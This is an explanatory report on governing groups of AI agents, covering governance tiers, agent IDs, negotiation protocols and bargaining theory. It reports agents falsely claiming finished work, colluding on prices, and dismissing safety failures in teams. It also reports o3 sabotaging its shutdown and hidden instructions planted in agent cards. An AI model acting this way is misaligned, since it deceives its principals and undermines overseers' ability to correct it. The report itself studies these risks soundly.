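# Governing groups of AI agents: delegation, monitoring, verification and coordination, compared with the law of firms and states

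## Why groups of AI agents need governing as groups

An AI agent is a software system that works towards a goal over many steps with little human direction. Most current agents are built around a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots. Other software runs the model in a loop. The model plans a step, the software carries it out (sends an email, runs some code, places an order) and returns the result to the model, and the model plans the next step. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, use this loop to decide what counts as an agent, so a program that answers one question and stops is not one. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for.

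A multi-agent system consists of two or more agents that can affect each other's actions or knowledge. Two agents that edit the same file qualify, even if they never exchange messages. It matters whether the agents share an objective. A planner, an executor and a reviewer that write software together have different jobs but one shared objective, whereas an agent trading in a market has its own objective and can pursue it at the others' expense. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) reserves the word "society" for populations of agents with their own objectives.

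Most work on AI safety concerns individual agents. Developers train them to refuse harmful requests, and owners restrict the tools they can use. Group-level governance applies rules to interactions (which agent may instruct another, who checks whose work, who speaks first) and to collective results, such as the prices that emerge in a market full of selling agents. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) reports experiments in which changing the order in which agents spoke produced large swings in the group's decisions, even though all the agents worked under identical standards. Inspecting the agents one by one would not reveal this effect, because the agents themselves had not changed.

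Single agents are already common in large companies. McKinsey's global survey, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), found that 40% of respondents at organisations with revenue above $1 billion reported scaling up their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. Benaich (2026) points out in *AI adoption in 2026* that the survey doesn't represent all firms, because more than a third of respondents worked at those very large organisations. Nationally representative data in the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) show that 17% to 20% of American businesses used AI of any kind between December 2025 and early May 2026.

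When Reid and colleagues consulted insurers, online marketplaces, financial firms and startups in mid-2026, they found organisations that had many AI agents but hardly ever connected them on purpose. Coding tools were the main exception, because in them a lead agent often starts several workers and gives each a piece of the job. But agents working for different people also meet without anyone planning it, in a shared calendar or codebase. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI test agents that should have worked separately organised themselves and pursued aims beyond their assigned tasks.

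### Three governance tiers

Suppose a company needs 1,000 pages translated. Its agent hires a translation supplier's agent for $10,000, and the supplier's agent passes 400 of the pages to a subcontractor's agent for $3,000. There are now three principals and two agreements, and the buyer is party to only one. If the job goes wrong, what anyone can do about it depends largely on the rules the principals already share. Reid and colleagues sort multi-agent systems into three tiers by the minimum common governance that binds any two interacting agents.

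Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent. It sets every agent's goals and permissions, holds all the records, can shut any agent down and can fix a fault without anyone else's consent. The translation job would be governed this way if the buyer, supplier and subcontractor were departments of one company. A real example is the trial by Telstra, the Australian telecommunications company, of agents that detect an outage and move critical network applications to healthy hardware.

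Federated governance covers agents from several organisations under an agreed set of rules. The participants may negotiate the rules themselves, or a platform may set them as a condition of joining, as a translation marketplace would. Walmart already has something close to this, with agents from the company Pactum negotiating with its suppliers within limits that Walmart sets. Humans still negotiate for the suppliers, so using agents on both sides would extend a system that already works. Under federated governance, each organisation controls its own agents, while the shared framework governs dealings between organisations through contract terms (what counts as "delivery", who arbitrates) and common infrastructure such as a shared log. No organisation can look inside a counterparty's agent or unilaterally reverse a completed deal.

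In open environments, agents deal with unfamiliar counterparties over public infrastructure that has no central authority. OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework released in January 2026, made such agents popular. They check in to flights and deal with companies' customer-service systems without any register of acceptable counterparties. The buyer's agent would be in this position if it had found the supplier's agent through a web search. Its owner can still limit what the agent may do, cap its spending and treat every counterparty as a possible adversary. Anything more requires collective action by standards bodies, consortia and governments. Reid and colleagues call the hoped-for result "polycentric governance", in which many independent authorities maintain shared standards and none is in charge. In August 2026, they judged the infrastructure for it largely immature.

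A system can drop a tier without its owner deciding anything. If a company builds a service agent for human customers and a customer sends an agent instead, the system now contains an agent that the company does not govern. Delegation has a similar effect. A buyer and supplier may trade under a marketplace's rules, but if the supplier's agent finds its subcontractor on the open web, a party that never accepted those rules now holds 400 of the buyer's pages.

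### How safe agents can make an unsafe group

The principals' conflicting interests are one source of trouble. The supplier receives $10 a page and pays the subcontractor $7.50, so it keeps $1,000 on the 400 pages it hands on. Every further cut in the subcontractor's price adds to that margin, while much of the risk of bad pages falls on the buyer. This can happen without any agent disobeying, and more faithful agents would not help, because each would press its own principal's interest harder.

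Human firms are familiar with dishonest employees, but their remedies only partly carry over to AI agents. Reid and colleagues point to simulations in which agents bargained in bad faith, and give the example of an agent that claims to have completed a job it never finished. The principal may not have ordered this. The agent can arrive at the tactic while running, from its reading of a loosely worded instruction, so a company that promised fair dealing can break its promise without knowing it. An employee who did this would risk dismissal, but the agent has nothing comparable to lose.

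Agents also often run on the same model and so make the same mistakes. Suppose the supplier's agent checks the subcontractor's pages, the buyer's agent checks them again, and each check misses one mistranslation in ten. If the misses are independent, one mistranslation in a hundred gets past both. If the agents are copies with identical blind spots, the second check catches nothing new and one in ten gets through. Real systems fall somewhere between, and even different models do not make independent mistakes. Reid and colleagues cite a test of more than 350 language models by Kim and colleagues. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Agreement among agents may therefore be weak evidence, as Törnberg argues, even when they are nominally distinct.

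Mistakes also spread from one agent to another. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 model made up a contact list of 93 people in the AI Village, a public experiment where agents from several companies share a digital workspace. Another agent, asked to look up the list, created an empty file with a fitting name, and the agents then treated the file as proof that the list existed. Four of them spent four days searching for it while humans repeatedly told them there was no list. The agents were different models from competing companies, so using different models did not by itself stop the error.

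Groups of agents also produce effects that no one can see in any single agent, and nine agents with one principal are enough to produce them. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had agents build a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient under $1,000. Treatment cost $4,000, discharge cost $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 95% means treating at least 27 people, which comes to $1,445 per patient even with no wasted treatment. The goals were deliberately incompatible, and the experiment measured which one the agents sacrificed.

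When a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, wrote programs to detect sepsis, the programs caught a share of cases about 59 percentage points lower than those written by a single agent. The team's agents kept to their assigned modules. They were less likely to check the assembled program for safety failures, and more likely to ignore or explain away the failures they saw. Srinivasan and colleagues describe this as diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on human bystanders. Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably help. An organisational change worked best, in which the manager wrote down the safety requirements for the whole system and gave one programmer the authority to fix any part of it. The gap varied widely between models and tasks. It was only about one and five points for two less capable models on the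 sepsis task, and Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of all on another task. An operator who tests an agent alone therefore learns little about how a team of its copies will behave.

A group can cancel out one agent's good conduct. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, simulated consultancies staffed by AI agents and gave them business problems taken from real enforcement cases. When some agents refused to work on a proposal, the others stopped emailing them and carried on. Across 12 tasks, the groups did better than single agents on business goals but worse on the developer's published standards of conduct. Refusals explained only about a fifth of the difference in conduct.

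*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) fairly objects that no study of this type establishes that the individual agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. The flaws may have been there all along, and the group may only have brought them out. That matters for theory, but it is less comforting for someone deploying a team, who would have tested the single agent, liked the result and still ended up with the worse system.

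When agents belong to many owners, their combined effects appear in markets. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, who found that margins rose by roughly 36% in places with two or three competitors after the stations adopted pricing software. The programs had no explicit channel for collusion. They were simpler than today's agents, but language-model agents have settled on similarly inflated prices in simulations. In other simulations, of fisheries and pastures, populations of language-model agents with neutral instructions usually depleted the shared resource quickly, although a sustainable strategy was available. A third possibility, still hypothetical, is that thousands of shopping agents switch to one insurer after a small discount, the insurer raises its price in response, and they all leave together for the next. An owner watching only one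 agent would see a sensible purchase, which is a reason to monitor the whole population of agents.

### The life of an agreement

The translation job has six steps, and each gives the parties a chance to prevent or repair some of these failures. First, the parties identify each other, so that the buyer knows which company is responsible for the supplier's agent. They then negotiate a price, a deadline and a standard of quality. The buyer's agent delegates the work by handing over the pages and granting limited authority to use them. Somebody monitors the work in progress and, when the pages come back, verifies that they are complete and accurate. If they are not, the buyer responds by withholding payment, demanding a correction or starting a dispute.

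Because there are two agreements, the whole cycle runs twice, and a failure in the agreement between supplier and subcontractor comes to light in the one between buyer and supplier. The supplier may do its own 600 pages properly, trust the subcontractor with the other 400, and deliver 1,000 pages to the buyer of which 400 are useless.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance*, a memo from a 2026 workshop held with the Brookings Institution, divides the work differently, into identifying, evaluating, monitoring, reporting and incentivising. Identification and monitoring appear in both lists. The other three concern whole populations of agents, and involve tasks such as testing how agents behave with other systems, reporting incidents before they spread, and using liability and insurance to reward careful operators.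 Two parties to a translation contract cannot do this work themselves, so it requires institutional design, the making of lasting rules for many agents at once.

### Signatures and credentials

Nearly every step relies on digital signatures. The signer holds a secret number, the private key, and publishes a matching public key. Software combines the private key with a document to compute a short code, the signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits both the key and that exact document, so the check fails if someone changes "400 pages" to "300 pages" after signing.

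If the subcontractor's agent signs a statement, called an attestation, that it delivered 400 pages on Monday, the supplier cannot alter the statement unnoticed, and the subcontractor cannot easily disown it. Reid and colleagues note that the signature on an activity record shows only that a participant committed itself to the record's accuracy. Likewise, the subcontractor's attestation does not show that the pages arrived or that the translation is good.

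An access credential is data that a computer system accepts as evidence that its holder may do certain things. Like a hotel key card, it can be limited to certain areas, expire at a set time, and be cancelled early. The buyer might issue the supplier's agent a credential to read the folder of source pages until the deadline. The subcontractor's agent would need a narrower one, covering only its 400 pages. Reid and colleagues advise against letting agents share an account or borrow their principal's login, because the records would then show which account acted but not which agent used it.

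The two tools are often used together. A marketplace can sign a statement that a certain public key belongs to the supplier's agent, and any buyer who trusts the marketplace can check it. The check establishes only a link to a key. Somebody may have stolen the key, copied the agent along with the key, or replaced the agent with another since the marketplace signed. Törnberg therefore holds that accountability has to rest on identifiable people or organisations who operate the agents, with records of what the agents did and which models they ran on.

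## Identifying agents and the people who answer for them

Suppose 400 of the 1,000 translated pages are useless. At $10 a page, the supplier owes the buyer $4,000, and the buyer holds an agreement whose signature matches the public key of the supplier's agent. If nobody knows who is behind that key, the buyer has no one to bill or sue. It can keep any money it has not yet paid and claim the supplier's deposit, if there is one. To recover more, it must identify the human or organisation behind the key, because AI agents are not legal persons.

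Finding that name can be difficult. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical household in 2030 that lets Anthropic's Claude speed up its internet connection. Claude starts 17 copies of itself, which bring in agents from several other companies. Three months later the FBI visits the home because its network has been using a defence contractor's access points. One of the routes was approved by an agent that identified itself as "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)", but nobody claims that agent, and some of the others no longer exist.

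Police can usually tie a crime to a human body, which can't be copied or divided. An agent consists of a model that thousands of other agents share, plus instructions, memory and a history of interactions, and a single conversation can run on chips in several data centres. Its operator can copy some of these parts without the others, or replace them one at a time until none of the original remains. Agents can also split a job among copies, merge the results and disappear when the job is done. Ordinary corporate login systems work poorly for such agents. *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (Coalition for Secure AI, 2026) points out that these systems are designed for long-lived human accounts, whereas agents are short-lived, update themselves and may act for many users at once.

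### Linking agents to names and records

Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, propose tackling such problems with shared systems outside the agents. They compare this to road safety, where driver training changes the drivers, and traffic lights change what happens when drivers meet. Their catalogue sorts these systems by three functions:

- Attribution connects actions and information to particular agents or people.
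- Interaction covers separate channels for agent traffic, oversight layers through which someone can stop an agent's action, protocols for communication between agents, and commitment devices, which make promises costly to break.
- Response covers ways to report incidents and to undo what an agent has done.

Some of these systems help even the first company that installs them. An oversight layer can catch a mistake even if no other company has one, but an ID for agents is useful only if other parties recognise it. A separate channel for agents falls somewhere between. If malicious text were spreading from agent to agent, the channel would let a website shut out agents and stay open to people, but only if most agents used it.

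Attribution has three parts, and the first is identity binding. Somebody authenticates a legal identity, for example by checking the supplier's company registration, and links it to an agent or to particular actions. A licence plate similarly links a car to a name in a registry. The link can lead to several parties, such as the employee who used the agent, the manager who reviewed its work and an insurer that agreed to cover it. Banks already verify their customers, so a payment by an agent can be traced to an account holder. Many other services record only a pseudonym, and in 2025 Chan and colleagues found no comparable system for agents that deal directly with each other.

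Certification covers claims about the agent itself. An auditor might certify which tools the supplier's agent can use, how much it may do without human approval, or that it deletes a client's pages after translating them. The buyer then has to check that the claim is true and that it concerns the agent they are dealing with. Some claims may be impossible to verify, such as a promise that an agent will never break a safety rule. Certifiers can also be careless. TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often did no checking at all, and Chan and colleagues cite evidence that sites with its seal were less trustworthy than those without, apparently because dubious sites had the most to gain from a seal.

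The third part, the agent ID, is a record that collects these links and certificates. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes the design. Each ID belongs to one instance of an AI system, roughly one user's continuous session with it, because two instances of the same model can behave quite differently. Under the two papers' combined designs, the ID of one of the supplier's agents might contain the following.

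| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Identifier | A code for the AI system, followed by a code for this instance |
| Deployer | The company that runs the system for the supplier |
| Legal identity | The supplier's company registration, visible to everyone or only to some |
| System card | The developer's description of the system's abilities and risks |
| Certificates | An auditor's statement that the agent deletes clients' pages |
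| Incidents | Reported failures of the system, or of this instance |
| Relatives | The agent that started this one, and any agents it has started |

If the supplier's agent starts five copies of itself to translate 120 pages each, the last field links them all to that agent. The subcontractor's agent would not appear there, because the supplier's agent hired it and did not create it, so an ID can leave a subcontract hidden.

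In the 2024 design, the deployer issues the IDs. A new session gets a new ID. A saved session keeps its ID when the user reopens it, so past incidents stay attached to it. If the user branches a conversation by asking for a different answer, each branch gets its own ID with a link to the common ancestor. Users can evade these links by pasting the old conversation into a new session. People who run a model on their own computers have no deployer to issue IDs, so Chan and colleagues suggest an automated service like the one that gives websites free security certificates.

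Whoever deals with the agent checks the ID. Encryption stops an attacker from altering the record on its way to the buyer, and the issuer's digital signature prevents forgery. An attacker might still attach a genuine ID to a different agent, so the 2024 paper proposes tying the ID cryptographically to each output. The buyer still has to trust the issuer, and even an honest issuer's record can be out of date. OpenAI released several new versions of GPT-4 without updating the model's system card, which as of April 2024 still dated from the first release.

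Revocation is the least developed part. A website can cancel an agent's access, but the agent can still use other websites. If the agent had an ID, several websites could report it to its deployer, and a deployer who read the reports could shut it down. The 2025 catalogue lists when a certificate should expire as an open question, and a long-running agent's behaviour may change after its audit. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), still asks the public how to issue, update and revoke agents' keys. It mentions one existing standard, SCIM, that could create and cancel agents' identities across many systems at once.

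### Thin and thick identity

Identity binding provides what Arbel and colleagues call thin identity, which ties each of an AI's actions to a human principal. They argue that law will also need thick identity, which sorts AIs into separate actors that persist over time and have stable, coherent goals. In the home network story, the FBI could use thin identity to find whoever sent the mysterious Claude. It would need thick identity to determine whether the 17 copies were one actor or 17, and whether the other companies' agents were part of it.

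Arbel and colleagues begin with principals who are dead, abroad or unable to pay, but they give more weight to principals who are easy to find and took reasonable care. Such people often cannot know what goals an agent picked up in training or predict what it will decide, and checking every decision would cost more than the agent saves. If a Walmart employee commits murder, courts may consider what Walmart could have done, but they also punish the employee, who knew the plan and could simply have dropped it. Arbel and colleagues want the law to be able to punish agents directly too, for instance by seizing assets that an agent needs for its goals.

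Such a penalty has to fall on the right agent. They imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna gets the blame for whatever either does. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't change Betty's behaviour. If each twin is happy as long as one of them prospers, Anna will confess to Betty's crimes, and the law has to treat the two as one person.

This last step is sound, because a penalty on the wrong agent deters nobody. The earlier steps are weaker. A careful principal escapes liability only if liability depends on carelessness. Many legal systems make the keeper of a dangerous animal pay without proof of fault, and a similar rule for agents would give principals a reason to deploy fewer agents or give them safer jobs, even if the principals could not foresee each decision. This rule would still fall short when the harm is too large for the principal to pay for. Thick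 identity helps in those cases only if the agent controls assets of its own, which is one reason Arbel and colleagues propose the algorithmic corporation, a company that humans own and AIs run. Compulsory insurance would cover some of those harms with thin identity alone.

It is also unclear whether there are stable actors to identify. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. Models that resisted shutdown did so more often when told in the prompt that the computer held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that some models extend their self-interest to copies of themselves. If a sentence in a prompt can change what an agent protects, a registry entry that fixes the agent's boundaries may soon be wrong.

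Their evidence that agents respond to incentives has a similar gap. Agents adapt to costs and obstacles during a task, and the authors built an online simulation in which language models change their behaviour as legal penalties change. But an agent that will be gone before a fine is imposed has less reason to avoid it.

Thin identity is enough for the translation job, since the buyer wants $4,000 from a company. The case for thick identity is stronger for agents that run for years on their own budgets with hardly any supervision.

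### One party posing as many

Starting another agent costs almost nothing, so one party can easily pose as many. Security researchers call this a Sybil attack. Chan and colleagues mention a multimillion-dollar fraud against Spotify, in which one person generated music and set up fake accounts to stream it. On a translation marketplace, a supplier could open 50 accounts to praise its own work. It could also use three agents to answer a buyer's request for three quotes, and the buyer would mistake the lowest quote for a competitive price.

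Digital signatures don't help here, because the supplier can create 50 keys as easily as one and all 50 signatures will be valid. With identity binding, the marketplace can see that one company is behind all the accounts and count them as a single reviewer. The marketplace still has to make that counting rule, since binding by itself doesn't limit how many agents a company may run.

A supplier can create many legal identities too. Arbel and colleagues note that many US states allow people to form a limited liability company without disclosing who owns it. A determined supplier could therefore register 50 companies. Each would require fees and paperwork, so binding makes the attack slower and more expensive but still possible. Binding gives less protection against borrowed or stolen identities, and none against 50 real companies that agree to praise one another.

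### Privacy

Counting reviewers by legal identity requires someone to know who they are. That may be harmless for a translation company, but it is risky for a whistleblower whose agent wants leaked documents translated. Chan and colleagues accept that less anonymity could endanger people, deter whistleblowers and discourage unusual ideas.

Leaving names out of the ID does not fully solve this. The 2024 paper explains that services could recognise a long-running agent across visits, much as cookies let advertisers follow a web browser, and so learn a great deal about its owner. Advertisers and political campaigns could then try to influence the agent in order to sway what the owner buys or how they vote. Attackers could use the same information to choose which agents to hijack.

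One response is to have a trusted intermediary hold the names. The buyer would see only that a verified party answers for the supplier's agent, and the intermediary would release the name if a dispute required it. Internet providers already do something similar when they identify a customer for a criminal investigation. An intermediary would protect the whistleblower from the other party to the deal, but hackers would target its database and a government might demand it. Chan and colleagues leave open who should be able to request a name, and on what grounds.

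The other reply is selective disclosure, which lets an agent prove one fact from a credential and keep the rest hidden. In one common method, the issuer signs a separate scrambled code for each fact. The holder reveals the facts it chooses, and anyone can check them against the signed codes. A supplier could prove that it is a registered company without giving its name. But if its agent shows the same identifier everywhere, services can still combine their records of it. The agent could use a new identifier for each service, but then five services that had trouble with it couldn't tell that it was the same agent. Tracing incidents across services is a major purpose of IDs, so some loss of privacy comes with the benefit.

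In 2024, Chan and colleagues therefore recommended only limited experiments. They thought IDs were most justified where agents make large payments or contact humans, and wanted services to keep admitting agents without IDs, perhaps with tighter limits on use. This distinction seems reasonable, since two registered companies that sign a $10,000 contract give up little privacy by naming themselves.

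### Standards in late 2026

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026. According to the consultancy IDMWORKS, it supports industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on authenticating and identifying agents. The concept paper by Booth and colleagues came out the same month. It proposes building on existing standards such as OAuth, which lets a user grant a program limited access without sharing a password, and SPIFFE, which gives running programs cryptographic identities.

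The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) in the programme of a November conference. The demonstration project was still only planned at that point. The project will begin with agents inside companies and agencies, and leave agents from untrusted outside sources for later. It therefore starts with singular governance, where one organisation can assign the identities, and will not at first help a buyer whose agent found the supplier's agent on the open web.

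Even inside companies, practice lags behind the standards. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, reports that people commonly give an agent their own password, so a shop may not be able to tell the agent from the customer. Others give it a long-lived key, which anyone who steals it can also use. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting such access tokens.

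The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, is exploring authenticators that would tie a consumer's AI agent to that consumer's identity. In August, NIST described this work as "still in early phases". *Agents are going rogue, and it's up to the identity sector* (McConvey, 2026) lists several bodies working on verifiable trust and human approval for agents, including FIDO and GLEIF, which oversees a worldwide system of identification codes for companies. In PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026), the intelligence official Doug Cossa said that the US government had no unified system across agencies for establishing the identity of its own AI agents.

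On 1 December the Decentralized Identity Foundation, which promotes digital credentials that do not depend on one central provider, published a summary of a survey of the competing protocols, *Mapping the Agentic AI Protocol Stack* (Edwards, 2026). Edwards runs two companies in the identity business and so has a stake in the outcome, but the survey relies on public data about downloads and coding activity, which are harder to inflate than announcements. According to the survey, developers have largely settled on A2A for communication between agents and MCP for access to tools. Identity and delegation are the least settled areas, with many competing approaches and no clear winner.

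The identity project with the most downloads, Cloudflare's Web Bot Auth, identifies the agent making a request. It does not establish whom the agent acts for or what that party authorised. A buyer who relied on it could work out which agent had delivered the 400 bad pages, but not whom to bill for them.

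## Automated negotiation and coordination between agents

The buyer's agent has to find a supplier's agent before the buyer can ask who is responsible for it. Under the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol, a supplier publishes an "agent card" at a fixed address on its website, a small file that lists what the agent can do, how to reach it and what kind of login it requires. The buyer's agent can fetch the card directly or find it through a catalogue. Jones and Blount (2026) explain in *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem* that there is no global register of cards, so each organisation chooses which catalogue to trust.

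*A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes three other objects that A2A defines. A message carries text, files or structured data. A task is a piece of work with its own number and a status, such as "working", "input required" or "completed". An artifact is whatever the task produces. In the translation job, the two agents would discuss price and deadline in messages, and the supplier's agent would open a task and return the translated pages as artifacts. The buyer's agent would never see the supplier's tools, memory or plans. Google released A2A in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation that June. More than 150 organisations now support it.

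The supplier's agent might use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, to read the translators' calendar before promising a date. A tool can also pause and prompt the user to confirm a step, such as one that costs money. The project's blog, Model Context Protocol (2026), reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main developer kits in July.

### What the protocols leave open

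These protocols can carry a negotiation, but they have no rules for conducting one. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026), a design for networks of agents, relies on A2A for bargaining but notes that the A2A specification doesn't define bargaining. If the supplier's agent writes "1,000 pages by Friday for $10,000" and the buyer's agent answers "agreed", A2A treats both as ordinary messages and has no rule for how long an offer stays open or when an answer creates a contract. Whether the exchange binds the two companies depends on the law and on any agreement they signed beforehand.

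Researchers worked on this problem long before language models. *G2CP* (2026) recounts how Singh and others proposed to define an agent's messages by the public commitments they create. For example, a supplier's promise to deliver on Friday would become a shared record that stayed open until the supplier kept, cancelled or broke the promise. Agents built on language models mostly write to each other in ordinary language instead.

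Agents that negotiate in ordinary language can misunderstand each other. According to *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2025), A2A and MCP standardise the format of messages but don't manage their meaning. Two agents could agree on "1,000 pages" while one counts pages of the original and the other counts standard pages of 250 words. Ghumare points out that a skill on an agent card consists of a name, some tags and a few examples, so the buyer's agent has to guess whether "legal translation" includes a sworn translator.

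Some cards are deliberately misleading. An attacker can copy a trusted supplier's card and change only the address, or hide instructions in a card for the agent that reads it. Even if a card is signed, the buyer has to decide whether to trust the signer.

A2A also doesn't establish whether the parties kept their terms. The supplier's agent reports its own work as "completed", and could do so after delivering 400 useless pages. *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (Kang and Diponegoro, 2026) adds that A2A doesn't define a tamper-evident log, so the two companies might later produce different histories of the same negotiation. Kang and Diponegoro compared five protocols and found no built-in way to take a vote, record dissent or pass a group's decision up to a human. The buyer's, supplier's and subcontractor's agents could message each other about choosing a common glossary,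 for example, but they would have to invent their own voting rules.

Payment protocols fill part of the gap. Jones and Blount describe a restaurant's agent that settles price and delivery with a supplier's agent over A2A, structures the checkout with the Universal Commerce Protocol, and uses a third protocol, AP2, to prove that it had authority to buy. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* provides for a signed record of the purchase and a linked signed record of the payment, which the parties can use as evidence in a dispute. These records could show what the buyer ordered, but not the quality of the translation.

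### Bargaining through a mediator

Two agents can haggle directly. A more ambitious design puts a neutral AI mediator between them. Each principal first briefs its own agent, called its delegate, which reads the relevant documents and asks about anything unclear. The buyer's delegate might learn that 200 of the 1,000 pages are safety instructions the company needs within a week, and the rest can wait a month. The supplier's delegate might learn that only two good translators are free this week, but six will be free from next week.

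A supplier that knew about the urgent pages could charge extra for them, and a buyer that knew about the six idle translators could hold out for a discount, so each delegate gives this information only to the mediator. The mediator has to use it without passing it on. A third party that both sides trust runs the mediator or, where more is at stake, the mediator runs on published code with cryptographic protection.

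The mediator then searches for terms that suit both sides. It might propose 200 pages in the first week and 800 by the end of the month, for $10,000. The two sides could easily have missed this option if they had haggled directly over one deadline for the whole job. If a proposal raises an important point that a delegate can't judge, such as whether the buyer would accept a less experienced translator for some chapters, the delegate asks its principal.

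Finally, each delegate brings the proposal to its principal and explains the trade-offs and how hard it would be to get more. The deal goes ahead if both principals approve.

People could try this kind of mediated negotiation today on small matters, such as the temperature of a shared office. For high stakes, the mediator would need better security than anyone can now provide, because it holds both sides' secrets. Even its proposals can reveal some of them. For example, a supplier that reads "200 pages in the first week" can guess that those pages are urgent. AI delegates that have learned to please their users may also praise a mediocre deal.

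Even if better engineering fixed all of this, the mediator would still depend on what the delegates report, and a delegate can often get its principal a better price by exaggerating.

### Why some good deals still fail

Suppose the buyer asks for one chapter a day early. Early delivery is worth between $0 and $100 to the buyer and would cost the supplier between $0 and $100 in overtime. Each side knows its own figure and considers every figure in that range equally likely for the other. The chapter should come early whenever the value exceeds the cost, which is true for half of all pairs of figures. But a buyer who would pay $90 has a reason to report less, and a supplier whose overtime costs $30 has a reason to report more.

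Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no bargaining procedure can fully solve this. When the possible values and costs overlap, as they do here, no procedure has all of these properties:

- The trade happens whenever the value exceeds the cost.
- Each side does best by reporting honestly, if it expects the other side to be honest.
- Neither side expects to lose by taking part.
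- Nobody from outside subsidises the deal.

To see why, suppose a mediator approves the trade whenever the buyer's value *v* exceeds the supplier's cost *c* by at least a margin *k*. To give both sides a reason to report honestly, the mediator must keep each side's report from affecting its own price. So the buyer pays *c* + *k*, the lowest value it could have reported and still got the chapter early. The supplier receives *v* − *k*, the highest cost it could have reported and still made the sale. A buyer who understates its value can't lower the price and may lose a good trade.

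The mediator pays out *v* − *k* and takes in only *c* + *k*, a loss of *v* − *c* − 2*k*. With no margin, every worthwhile trade happens and the mediator loses *v* − *c* each time, which is the whole gain from the trade. A larger margin reduces the loss but blocks some worthwhile trades. In the remaining trades, the gap between value and cost averages *k* + (100 − *k*)/3, because small gaps are more common than large ones. The mediator breaks even when this average equals 2*k*, which gives *k* = 25.

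| | No margin | Margin of $25 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of pairs that trade | 50% | 28% |
| Average gain per pair | $16.67 | $14.06 |
| Mediator's average loss per pair | $16.67 | $0 |

Without a subsidy, no procedure does better in this case than the $25 margin, which captures 27/32, or about 84%, of the possible gains. If the early chapter is worth $50 to the buyer and costs the supplier $30, the $20 difference is below the margin, so the chapter arrives on the ordinary date and the two sides forgo that $20.

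The theorem still holds when bargaining becomes cheaper, because it already assumes that bargaining costs nothing. The loss comes from private information and each side's freedom to walk away. More rounds of haggling don't prevent it either. For any procedure, a mediator could ask both sides for their figures and play their best strategies for them, so the result for mediators applies to every procedure.

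The theorem does not apply if both sides know that the value exceeds the cost, because they can then fix a price in between and always trade. Both sides may well know this about the translation contract as a whole. Myerson and Satterthwaite also assume that money adds to or subtracts from what a trade is worth to each side. Garratt and Pycia (2015) relax this assumption in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* and find that efficient trade is often possible. Bargaining over several things at once can also help. Figueroa (2026) shows in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* that the cost of getting everyone to take part may fall when the things differ but can partly replace each other.

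AI could also let a mediator check private information. If the mediator could read the supplier's payroll without revealing it, it would not have to rely on the supplier's word about overtime. The buyer's figure is harder to check, because a company's accounts don't show how much it wants a chapter on Tuesday rather than Wednesday.

### What happened when agents traded

The theory is about parties who respond to incentives, and language models don't always do so. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) tested two models in 30 sealed-bid auctions each, where bidding one's true value is always the best strategy. The item always went to the bidder who valued it most, but one model bid its exact value every time and the other did so only once, though it usually came close.

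Albayaydh and Zhao also tested whether stricter rules improve bargaining between two agents. With a fixed order of offers and replies, every negotiation ended in a deal. In free conversation, about 97% did with one model and 93% with the other. Only one or two negotiations in 30 failed, so stricter rules had little room to raise the rate of deals. A task in which three agents had to divide goods fairly worked in only 4.2% of trials, too few to analyse.

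Many-sided markets are harder for agents. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) simulated a market where agents for 100 customers dealt with agents for 300 businesses. A customer might want certain dishes from a Mexican restaurant with outdoor seating. The customer's agent searched for restaurants, questioned their agents, received offers and paid for one. An order counted as a success only if it met every requirement, and a successful order was worth more to the customer if the price was lower.

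When the search returned the three best matches, agents running GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total benefit for customers. They did worse with an ordinary keyword search. As the list of results grew from three businesses to 100, customers' total benefit fell by 4% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on a setting that limited its reasoning, and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

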